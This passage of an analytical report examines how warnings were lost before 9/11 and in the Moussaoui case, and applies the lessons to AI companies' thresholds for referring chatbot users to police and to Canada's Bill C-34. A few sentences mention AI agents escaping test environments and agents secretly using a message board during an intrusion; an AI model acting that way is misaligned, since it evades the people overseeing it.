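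The Bin Laden analyst wrote a to-do list on a yellow sticky note and briefly told her supervisor about the memo. She also sent the memo to an analyst in another field office, asking her to "let me know if anything strikes you". The other analyst didn't reply because nothing in it stood out to her. The Bin Laden unit was busy with reports of imminent attacks, and its analyst did not return to the memo before 11 September.

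The third reader was an agent on New York's Bin Laden squad. He thought the theory was faulty and one suspect's connection to bin Laden "tenuous, at best". Williams had wanted this sort of expert criticism, but he had marked New York's copy as requiring no action. The agent didn't tell Williams or headquarters what he thought, and Williams never asked what had happened to his memo.

The Inspector General found that nobody had broken the FBI's rules, and mostly blamed the rules themselves. What the memo could have achieved is also easy to exaggerate. It identified none of the hijackers. The authorities later arrested one man Williams had mentioned, but a court released him because prosecutors had no evidence connecting him to the attacks. Williams expected objections about racial profiling, and his visa proposal would have covered thousands of students. The 9/11 Commission concluded, in the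 chapter *The System Was Blinking Red*, that prompt action on the memo would not have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take its August arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student, more seriously.

### Two hijackers the CIA already knew about

The CIA had much more specific evidence about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 its officers tracked al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and learned that he had an American visa. They did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted border officials.

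The two men flew on to Bangkok, where American officials lost them. Officials there reported losing them on 13 January, according to another 9/11 Commission chapter, *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004). The next day the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the men. On 15 January the men landed in Los Angeles.

In March a cable from Bangkok reported al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Laden unit opened it, but none acted on it, and the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. CBS News reported that the CIA's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one cable about the two men. The CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, from officers the inspector general had criticised, says they found serious problems with nearly every charge they could check. Some of the loss was deliberate.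 VOA's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks* describes a CIA supervisor who stopped an agent from sending the FBI information about one of the hijackers.

In January 2001 an informant identified another man in the Kuala Lumpur photographs as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship USS Cole three months earlier. This made al-Mihdhar look much more dangerous. The CIA and FBI shared the informant, but the FBI agent who worked with him did not understand the informant's languages, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The agent later received the reports that the CIA circulated, but the identification was only in more detailed internal CIA reports that he could not see.

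On 11 June an FBI analyst showed some of the photographs to agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. They asked why anyone had followed the men, but she knew little and believed the rules barred her from sharing most of that. A CIA analyst in the room knew about al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he thought he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Al-Mihdhar, who had left the United States in June 2000, received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

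Work on the case resumed because a CIA official on loan to the FBI asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to reread the files in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable from March 2000 and understood at once what it meant. Three days later both men were on the watchlist, about nineteen months after the CIA had learned of al-Mihdhar's visa.

The request to find al-Mihdhar reached New York on 28 August, marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. An agent from the Cole investigation wanted to help, but the FBI analyst told him, wrongly, that the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases barred him from doing so. The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

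The 9/11 Commission doubts that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda found ways to continue when some of its operatives failed to enter the country. But it thinks that detaining them in August 2001 could have derailed the plan.

### Alarm at the top, names at the bottom

Senior officials were already alarmed. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001 the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden. In June American forces in six countries went to their highest level of alert, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later said that "the system was blinking red".

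But the reports contained few details about time, place or method, and most pointed to targets abroad. Agencies working overseas knew how to respond to such threats, but domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one. At a briefing on 5 July, officials from several domestic agencies understood that they were not to send warnings to their field staff. A representative of the immigration service asked for a summary she could share but never received one.

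So the people at the top expected an attack but had no suspects to look for, and the people working on suspects did not connect them with the expected attack. The 9/11 Commission asked who had the job of managing the case of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, and wrote that one answer was "everyone had the job". The CIA's head of operations told the commission that everyone involved was responsible. The director of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct the work. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have found al-Hazmi's full name in its own database, but waited to be asked. The commission compared these agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests without an attending physician to make them work as a team. Much the same happened at OpenAI in 2026, where separate teams each dealt with their own alert before the Hugging Face intrusion.

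No government could have put a person in charge of following up each warning. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were tens of thousands of them, and probably hundreds of thousands. The cases of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi are a fairer test, because the CIA had already singled them out.

### Four kinds of loss

These cases contain four different kinds of loss:

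- **The reader never receives the warning.** Five of the eight people to whom Williams addressed his memo did not see it in time.
- **A summary drops the detail or the doubt.** The president's briefing of 6 August 2001 mentioned possible preparations for hijackings and about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. The next day's version for a wider group of officials had the same title but left out both.
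- **No one is responsible for joining the warning to other reports.** In 1998 an FBI agent in Oklahoma City had recorded a pilot's observation that large numbers of Middle Eastern men were taking flying lessons at local airports. Nobody put that memo beside Williams's.
- **No answer returns to the sender.** Williams did not learn that an expert in New York disagreed with him, so he could neither improve his argument nor drop it.

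Better software would have delivered Williams's memo to all eight people, but each could still have assumed that one of the other seven was dealing with it, as the many readers of the CIA's cables may have done.

### What five careful readers can lose

Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels, and each level passes on 90% of the true warnings it receives. Only 59% of true warnings (0.9⁵) get through all five. The chain loses about four in ten, even though nobody in it looks careless. For 90% to get through, each level would have to pass on about 98%.

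This calculation assumes that a warning's chance of getting past one level does not depend on whether it got past the others. In practice, colleagues often share a blind spot. If all five people distrust hunches without a named target, the first will stop most of them, and the other four will have few left to stop. In the extreme case, all five levels would reject the same 10% of warnings, and the other 90% would arrive.

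A backup channel is much less useful if it tends to lose the same warnings as the first. With two independent chains that each deliver 59% of true warnings, about 83% would arrive by at least one route. If both chains lose exactly the same warnings, the figure stays at 59%.

People can also make each other's errors worse. If each person trims some of the detail that made a warning convincing, the next has less reason to pass it on. If five people in turn pass on 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the true warnings they receive, only about 15% get through all five.

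The chain does have a purpose. If each level also passes on half of the false warnings it receives, only about 3% of those reach the top. Removing two of the five levels would raise the share of true warnings that arrive from 59% to 73%, but four times as many false ones would arrive with them. (These rates are all invented, and a company would need to measure its own.)

### How doubt disappears from a summary

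A warning can also arrive on time but mean something different to its reader than to its writer. In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, what odds he had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed the odds were much lower.

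Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Their estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. They had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was.

Kent proposed attaching numbers to a few standard phrases. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

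After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, according to the National Intelligence University. American analysts now have a common scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence:

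| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely |
| 55–80% | Likely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance |
| 20–45% | Unlikely |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance |

A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome and says analysts seldom use it. The writer has sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the reader.

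For an AI company, the bigger problem is that the scale works badly for rare dangers. In the invented queue described earlier, an account that reviewers kept had a 6.7% chance of being dangerous. On this scale that is "very unlikely", and a manager who saw only those words might close the case, even though the account was about 67,000 times as likely to be dangerous as the average one. Reviewers who can estimate the chance should therefore report it together with the base rate.

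Often the reviewer won't be able to give a number honestly. Another part of *ICD 203* may then help more, because it tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, which developments would change it. If the reviewer writes "We have read one conversation and don't know whether he owns a gun" instead of "Possible threat," the manager knows what to look for next.

### Remedies, and how each could fail

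The simplest remedy for a thin summary is to send the original evidence with it. A manager who has the conversation can check whether "violent fantasy" is a fair description. It isn't public whether the managers who turned down the Tumbler Ridge referral read the conversations themselves or someone's account of them. A busy manager may not read everything attached, so the reviewer should also mark the passages the judgement depends on.

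Giving each case a named owner would address the problem of everyone being responsible for it. The Phoenix memo nearly had an owner. The analyst in the Bin Laden unit had agreed to take it, but she had no time, and her supervisor never saw it. An owner therefore needs a way to hand a case back, and the case should stay open until somebody else accepts it. After the attacks, the head of the FBI section concerned ordered staff to assign such tasks to supervisors as well as analysts.

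Deadlines can help too, but the FBI already had some. Its software allowed 60 days when nobody set a shorter limit, so the deadline for the Phoenix memo would have been 25 September. The pressure to close tasks promptly was one reason the first analyst closed hers before the work was done. A better deadline would be for a reply telling the sender what the reader concluded and who has the case now.

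Even short replies take time. The chief of the radical fundamentalist unit said he reviewed 30 to 45 memos a day. At five minutes each, replies would have taken him two and a half to nearly four hours a day. A company could require a reply only when the sender asks for a judgement.

The fourth remedy is a regular meeting where people compare weak signals. It worked for a few weeks in December 1999, after Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members and an American customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The government then shared information widely, even with local police and airport managers, but relaxed afterwards. The 9/11 Commission thought the sharing mattered at least as much as the existing public anxiety about computer failures at the millennium.

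At the meeting in New York on 11 June 2001, one participant had enough information to start a search for al-Mihdhar but didn't share it. This shows the risk of relying on meetings alone. The chair of such a meeting should ask each participant what they know about the case and whether there is anything they believe they can't share. If there is, somebody should find out that day whether the restriction really applies.

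### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, has proposed such a meeting for AI. In an August 2026 essay, which the Oman Observer published as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, she compares recent incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion, with the warnings of 2001. She wants the federal government to bring together technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models, and ask what the "most dangerous plausible story" behind them could be.

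Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the evidence for and against each scenario, what is still unknown and steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law, and points to a CISA programme in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats.

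Her plan would make someone specific responsible for putting the separate pieces of information together, which the government did not do in 2001. It would also let one company learn that another had seen the same odd behaviour. But the council could discuss only what companies brought to it, so a warning would first have to get through the company. In early July 2026 the OpenAI leaders handling the compromised server did not know that agents had been using a message board, so they could not have told a council about it.

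Her question could also push the council towards false alarms. A group that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will nearly always find one, and the official who receives these stories may soon treat them as routine. Easterly acknowledges that not every warning deserves drastic action, and asking for the evidence against each scenario should help. The council could also give each scenario a probability and check the forecasts' accuracy after six months.

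Classification is another difficulty, because engineers without security clearance could not read a classified assessment of their own systems. They might be no better informed than the immigration official who asked for a summary in July 2001. The government would need to write an unclassified version with enough technical detail for them to use.

Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House now has an AI task force, but CISA is not on it. Experts told him that the group could therefore struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the task force discussed ways to encourage those operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. AI companies have a similar reason to withhold information, since California has used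 OpenAI's own disclosures in a lawsuit against the company.

### Sharing warnings about users

Easterly's essay covers the behaviour and capabilities of AI models and does not mention users' conversations. That limit is worth keeping, because a user's conversation may contain a medical history, a confession or a stranger's name. In the invented queue, if the company sent a council every account its reviewers kept, officials would read the private conversations of about fourteen harmless people for every dangerous one. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, by contrast, a company can often share the logs without exposing anybody's private life, provided it removes any customer data.

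Showing a warning to more people would not necessarily make anyone safer. Dozens of people read the CIA's cables about al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi without getting the information to those who could have looked for the two men. If a user's conversation is worrying, it would probably be better for a few named people to read all of it than for fifty to read a summary. The company could record each time someone opened the file, and let staff elsewhere search for a match, such as a second account or the same named target, without reading the text. If they found one, the owner of the case would decide who else needed to see the file.

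## How much evidence should be enough to act

On 15 August 2001 a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui. Moussaoui had no pilot's licence and about 50 hours' training in small aircraft, yet he had paid more than $8,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. He said he only wanted to learn to take off and land. That evening Harry Samit, an agent in the FBI's Minneapolis office, wrote "We really don't know what we have here" in a message reproduced in Famous Trials' *Information Concerning an Impending Terrorist Threat Known Prior to 9/11*.

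The next day agents arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his permission to be in the United States. He refused to let them search his laptop, so they needed a warrant. They spent the next two weeks arguing with FBI headquarters about whether they had enough evidence for one. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed the argument.

The agents could seek either of two warrants to search the laptop. A criminal warrant required probable cause that the laptop held evidence of a crime. A warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which a secret court grants in spying and terrorism cases, required probable cause that Moussaoui was the agent of a foreign power, a term that includes terrorist groups. The agents tried for the FISA warrant first because, if they asked for a criminal warrant and failed, the FISA court might suspect them of using an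 intelligence warrant to rescue a weak criminal case.

On 22 August the FBI's Paris office passed on a French report that Moussaoui had recruited a man to fight in Chechnya for a rebel leader, Ibn Khattab. Someone who had known the recruit called Moussaoui "the dangerous one". Headquarters replied that Khattab's rebels were not a "recognized" foreign power, meaning one the government had already named to the FISA court. On 27 August a headquarters supervisor complained that Minneapolis was getting people "spun up". The acting head of the Minneapolis terrorism squad answered, according to his notes, that he wanted to stop Moussaoui from crashing an aircraft into the World Trade Center. The supervisor replied, "You have a guy interested in this type of aircraft. That is it." He later said he had never heard the remark about the World Trade Center.

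The FBI then arranged to deport Moussaoui to France, where the police could search his belongings. He was still in custody on 11 September, and a judge granted a criminal warrant within hours of the attacks.

### How headquarters understood the standard

The Supreme Court had defined probable cause in 1983 as a "fair probability", judged from all the circumstances. It doesn't require guilt to be more likely than innocence. But Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's lawyer, took it to mean about 51%, and she believed that local prosecutors wanted 75% or 80%, though they disputed this. The headquarters supervisor told senators in a closed hearing that he had not known that probable cause was the standard for a FISA warrant. Like Sherman Kent's colleagues with "serious possibility", these people had different amounts in mind when they argued about whether the evidence was enough.

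The demand for a "recognized" group was also stricter than the law required. James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that took FISA requests to court, told the Inspector General that a foreign power could be as small as two people and need not have a well-known name. But nobody at the FBI asked his office about Moussaoui, and staff instead made cautious guesses about what its lawyers would accept.

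The Inspector General's report called headquarters unduly conservative and criticised staff for weighing each fact on its own, though it did not conclude that Minneapolis had been right about the warrant. It found that probable cause was unclear by the practice of the time, and Baker thought the case was "not a slam dunk". An imam had told Moussaoui's travelling companion by phone that he had heard the two men wanted to "go on Jihad", and the companion told him not to talk about it then. A unit chief said the word had many meanings. The companion had also written a will, but many Muslims do. As in Israel in 1973, each answer was reasonable, but nobody considered the facts together. After headquarters ruled out a FISA warrant, the agents had nothing to lose by seeking a criminal one, but no one raised the possibility.

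The standard staff applied in practice had also become stricter. According to the Minneapolis notes, the supervisor said that a year or a year and a half earlier "we could have rammed this through". Baker recalled that the FISA court had approved many requests quickly around the millennium, when fear of an attack was high. Yet the 9/11 Commission records that the CIA's counterterrorism chief rated the threat at 7 out of 10 in May 2001, compared with 8 at the millennium, and that threat reports grew more urgent in June and July.

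An early search might not have stopped the attacks. When agents finally searched Moussaoui's laptop and notebooks, they found no plans and no names that connected him directly to the hijackers. More useful information, that he had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, came from Britain on 12 and 13 September, three weeks after the FBI had first asked for it.

The supervisor had also refused to treat the request as an emergency, because that required information about an "imminent act of terrorism". OpenAI's standard for going to the police also uses the word "imminent".

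### "Imminent and credible"

When OpenAI's staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, they were looking for "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since consulted mental health, behavioural and police experts and loosened its criteria. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI made the change because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI never published the old criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers had to find all three or only gave them a lot of weight.

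Requiring a named target, a weapon and a time would exclude many real cases. Some people have not chosen a date, or are still unsure whether they will do anything. Some already own a gun and have no reason to mention it, and others look up the building on a map instead of asking a chatbot. Each added requirement excludes more cases. Suppose that half of dangerous users name a target, 60% mention a weapon and 20% give a time, and that these are independent. Requiring all three would catch only 6% of dangerous users, while requiring at least two would catch 40%.

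The looser rule also catches more harmless people. In the invented queue from earlier in this report, the software flagged 90 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones. If 10% of the harmless users name a target, 10% mention a weapon and 2% give a time, the two rules compare like this:

| Rule | Dangerous accounts referred | Harmless accounts referred |
|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing | 5 | 20 |
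| Any two of the three | 36 | 1,360 |

About one in five of the people reported under the strict rule is dangerous, which is a high rate for something so rare, but the rule misses 85 of the 90 dangerous people. The looser rule finds about 31 more of them and also reports about 1,340 more harmless people. Which rule is better depends on how bad we judge each kind of mistake to be.

Requiring a threat to be imminent causes a separate problem. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the June 2025 review, so it was not imminent at the time in any ordinary sense, and the staff who decided against a referral may have judged imminence correctly. An imminence rule suits cases where the only useful response is to send police immediately. It suits slow-moving cases much less well, even though they give relatives, doctors and police more time to act.

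The standard that OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, yet the company says it would now refer the June 2025 account. Either its reviewers would have judged an attack to be near when it was months away, or "imminent" now means something closer to "serious". Both would be defensible, but the policy doesn't make clear which applies. It also matters how many other accounts from that month would meet the new criteria, and OpenAI has not given a number.

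### Working out a threshold

The rule for choosing a threshold takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is really dangerous. Let *B* be the harm that the company averts by acting on a true case, and *C* the harm that it does by acting on a false one. If the company acts, it can expect to avert *p* × *B* and to cause (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is better than doing nothing when

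*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In 1975, the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula of this kind for deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor uses similar reasoning.

If averting an attack is worth 200 times as much as avoiding a false referral, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Other values give very different answers:

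| *B* compared with *C* | Threshold | Harmless people for each dangerous one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 10 |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 50 |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last column describes only cases that just reach the threshold. Most referrals would rest on stronger evidence.

About 2.2% of the extra people reported under the looser rule were dangerous. That is enough if *B* is 200 times *C*, barely enough at 50 times, and far too little at 10 times. Two reviewers who read the same files and agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to call the police.

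*B*, the harm that acting would avert, is easy to overestimate. It is less than the harm of the attack, because the police may visit, find no grounds to intervene and leave. If a referral prevents the attack in only one true case in ten, a *B* of 200 times *C* falls to 20 times *C*, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 4.8%, and the looser rule fails. The right threshold for the Tumbler Ridge account therefore depends partly on how likely the police were to prevent the shooting.

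*C* depends on whose harm is counted. For a company, a false referral may mean an angry customer and a bad headline, while a miss may mean 41 lawsuits. For the person referred, a false referral may mean a police search or a lost job. A company that uses only the harm to itself in the formula will get a threshold that suits the company. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* exactly, but writing down rough values would at least show what the company had assumed.

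### Police capacity and milder steps

The formula treats each case as if the police had unlimited time. In the invented queue, reviewers kept 72 dangerous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose the police can properly investigate 200 of these. If the company sends all 1,072 and the police pick 200 at random, they will investigate about 13 dangerous people. If the company can rank the cases well enough that its top 200 include 40 dangerous ones, it should send only those 200, even if every case it holds back would pass the 0.5% test. The police would then investigate about three times as many dangerous people.

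Capacity therefore sets a second threshold that may be well above the first and will vary from place to place. A large city may have a unit that assesses threats, while a small town has a few officers on duty. OpenAI's promise of direct contacts with Canadian police could help if the police use them to tell the company which referrals were useful.

A referral is also not the only thing a company can do. Each possible step has its own *B* and *C*, and so its own threshold. The values below are invented, in arbitrary units:

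| Step | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user a crisis service | 20 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Read the user's other conversations | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Alert a parent or chosen contact | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% |
| Refer the user to the police | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Ban the account | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |

The first three steps need less evidence than a referral because they do much less damage when the company is wrong. Reading more can also change *p*. A vague conversation with a *p* of 0.3% may turn out to come from a crime novelist, or from someone who asked about a named school the week before.

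But a milder step doesn't always need less evidence. On these figures, a ban needs almost ten times as much evidence as a referral, because it does so little to stop an attack. A company may still ban someone for breaking its rules, which requires no prediction, but OpenAI's ban in June 2025 was a weak way to prevent violence.

OpenAI has been adding steps between doing nothing and calling the police. In April it described alerts to parents when reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, and said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company announced in a 30 October post that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs, and will be able to end a chat with someone who is fixating on violence. If that happens repeatedly, OpenAI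 may pause the account. It did not define the warning signs or publish how many accounts it has paused, so outsiders cannot yet tell how low these thresholds are.

Automatically ending a conversation cuts off a lonely, angry person while they are talking to something, and they may then open another chatbot.

### The case against a low threshold

The formula weighs the benefit to possible victims against the harm to other people who have done nothing wrong. At a threshold of 0.5%, a company would be willing to report about 200 innocent people to reach one dangerous one, and those 200 never agreed to bear that harm. Someone can accept every number in the calculation and still think it is wrong to treat people as suspects on such slight evidence.

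Governments usually accept a version of this. The FBI held Moussaoui's laptop for almost four weeks and could not open it without a judge's permission. A chatbot company can already read what its users write and can volunteer it to the police without a judge's approval. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion article from a Canadian legal advocacy group, warns that the bill described in the last part of this section may give the police private conversations for which they would otherwise need a judge's authorisation. The point doesn't depend on the author's politics, which may put some readers off. The lower a company's threshold is, the more often the police will obtain private writing on evidence that a court might have rejected.

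A police visit can also go badly. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore after going to her home to check on her wellbeing. In December 2017 an officer in Wichita, Kansas, killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed man, after a stranger falsely reported a hostage-taking at his address. Such deaths are rare, but a low threshold means more visits. If one wrong referral in 10,000 led to a death, 200 wrong referrals would cause 0.02 deaths on average. If there were 200 wrong referrals for each dangerous person referred, and referring a dangerous person saved one life in every ten cases, these deaths alone would cancel a fifth of the gain. An officer who expects a future mass murderer may also be more frightened, and so more dangerous, than one on an ordinary call.

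People may also stop confiding in chatbots, which would harm the many users who discuss violent thoughts they will never act on, and would deprive the company of evidence. Suppose the company refers 40% of dangerous users, and a looser rule raises that share to 60%. If a third of dangerous users hear about the rule and stop writing anything revealing, the share falls back to 40%, while the company still refers more innocent people than before.

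There is some evidence from psychotherapy that requiring more warnings can do harm. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with and without laws that oblige therapists to warn about dangerous patients. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided difficult patients. This is only one study, states did not adopt the laws at random, and the result may not apply to chatbots. But the laws were meant to prevent violence, so the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

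The police may not be able to use the referrals they receive. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's national tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. The tip line was handling more than a million tips a year, and its staff closed this one without sending it to the Miami office. Five weeks later, Cruz murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. If an AI company sent more low-quality referrals, it would make such mistakes more likely, while having a record that it had done its part.

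The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that governments should begin by making companies disclose their standards for escalation and publish yearly totals of what they report. In February a Canadian minister had to summon executives to a meeting to find out what OpenAI's policy was. If the disclosed standards look too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better than a ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, but he thinks people should judge a company by its process and whether it followed it. He also warns that a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including email and stored documents.

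Companies should disclose their thresholds first, because nobody can sensibly demand a lower one without knowing whether the current one is 50% or 0.5%. Disclosure would not settle where the threshold belongs, however, and a company that published its criteria in full would also show people how to evade them.

The political scientist Richard Betts made a more general objection in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that intelligence failures are inevitable and that every remedy for missed warnings has drawbacks. If analysts always assume the worst, their government pays for constant alerts and may provoke the enemy it fears. A more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive to the next alarm. Betts ended by recommending some "tolerance for disaster".

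The Moussaoui case illustrates his point. In September 2000 Justice Department lawyers told the FISA court about errors in roughly 75 applications. The court later banned one FBI supervisor from appearing before it, and the department opened an investigation. These were sensible responses to careless surveillance requests, but the Inspector General believes they also made staff apprehensive about unusual cases, including this one. In June 2001 the headquarters supervisor had warned the Minneapolis case agent by email that "there are a few folks looking for scalps these days."

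That example shows that Betts's argument applies in both directions, because the harm there was a missed warning. The argument doesn't favour a high threshold over a low one, but it does mean that a company can't lower its threshold without some drawback.

Together, these objections make a strong case against referring users to the police at a threshold of about 0.5%, at least until a company knows how often referrals help. They are much weaker against reading a worrying conversation more carefully, though that is still an intrusion. Hardly any of them apply to a company's own AI agents, where a false alarm mostly means some days of testing, so a very low threshold is easy to defend there.

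### What American companies have to report

OpenAI's figures show how much a legal duty can change the amount of reporting. The company made more than 200 referrals over possible violence in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, it sent 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for them. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or around 300 for every violence referral.

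The 300-fold difference has possible explanations other than how much OpenAI cares about each problem. Federal law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though not to look for it. This material is also easier for a reviewer to judge, because an illegal image is itself the evidence and software can often match it to a known file, whereas a violent conversation is only a clue to what somebody may do later.

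Mandatory reporting of child abuse material gives some idea of what a duty to report violence would do. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out urgent cases from the mass of reports, many of which lacked useful detail. Companies also misjudge images. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that Google had flagged a father who photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

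For threats of violence, the main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, permits disclosure but does not require it. A provider may give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay. This may be one reason companies write "imminent" into their standards, since a slow-moving danger fits the exception less clearly. One question in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits is whether American courts will find a duty to warn in general negligence law.

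California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty concerns the models themselves, so it covers events such as a loss of control that injures somebody, but not a user's plan to attack a school.

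### Canada's Bill C-34

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would regulate social media and the larger chatbots. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This is one of the milder steps, and its threshold is correspondingly low, since the user only has to express the intention.

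The chatbot sections would require each company to submit a digital safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission, but they contain no duty to tell the police. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", by which the company decides whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police or another police force. It would also give the number of notifications, the forces notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything that might prejudice an investigation.

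This is close to what Geist asked for in February. The words "if any" mean a company could comply by stating it has no criteria, though few would want to publish that. The bill also defines the relevant content as giving "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, a much lower standard than "imminent and credible". Companies would not have to report everything that meets this standard, but some may start treating it as the official threshold, which is the fear behind the Epoch Times article. The government's Charter statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

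The bill is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments pass. He cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee, but most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for people under 16 and about the definition of hatred.

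*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. On that timetable, Canadians would probably not see the first safety plans before 2028, even if the bill passes quickly. The bill would also let the government make regulations about chatbot users who express an intention to kill or injure someone. It does not specify what those regulations could require, so a later government might try to use them to create a duty to call the police.

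## Who has the right to act, and who has the right to close a case

A threshold sets how much evidence staff need, but someone must still decide whether a case meets it, and someone else may be able to overrule them. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Their managers reversed the advice before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

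### The Challenger teleconference

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so the seals might close too slowly. The coldest launch so far had been a year earlier, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C) and more soot got past them than on any other flight. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C).

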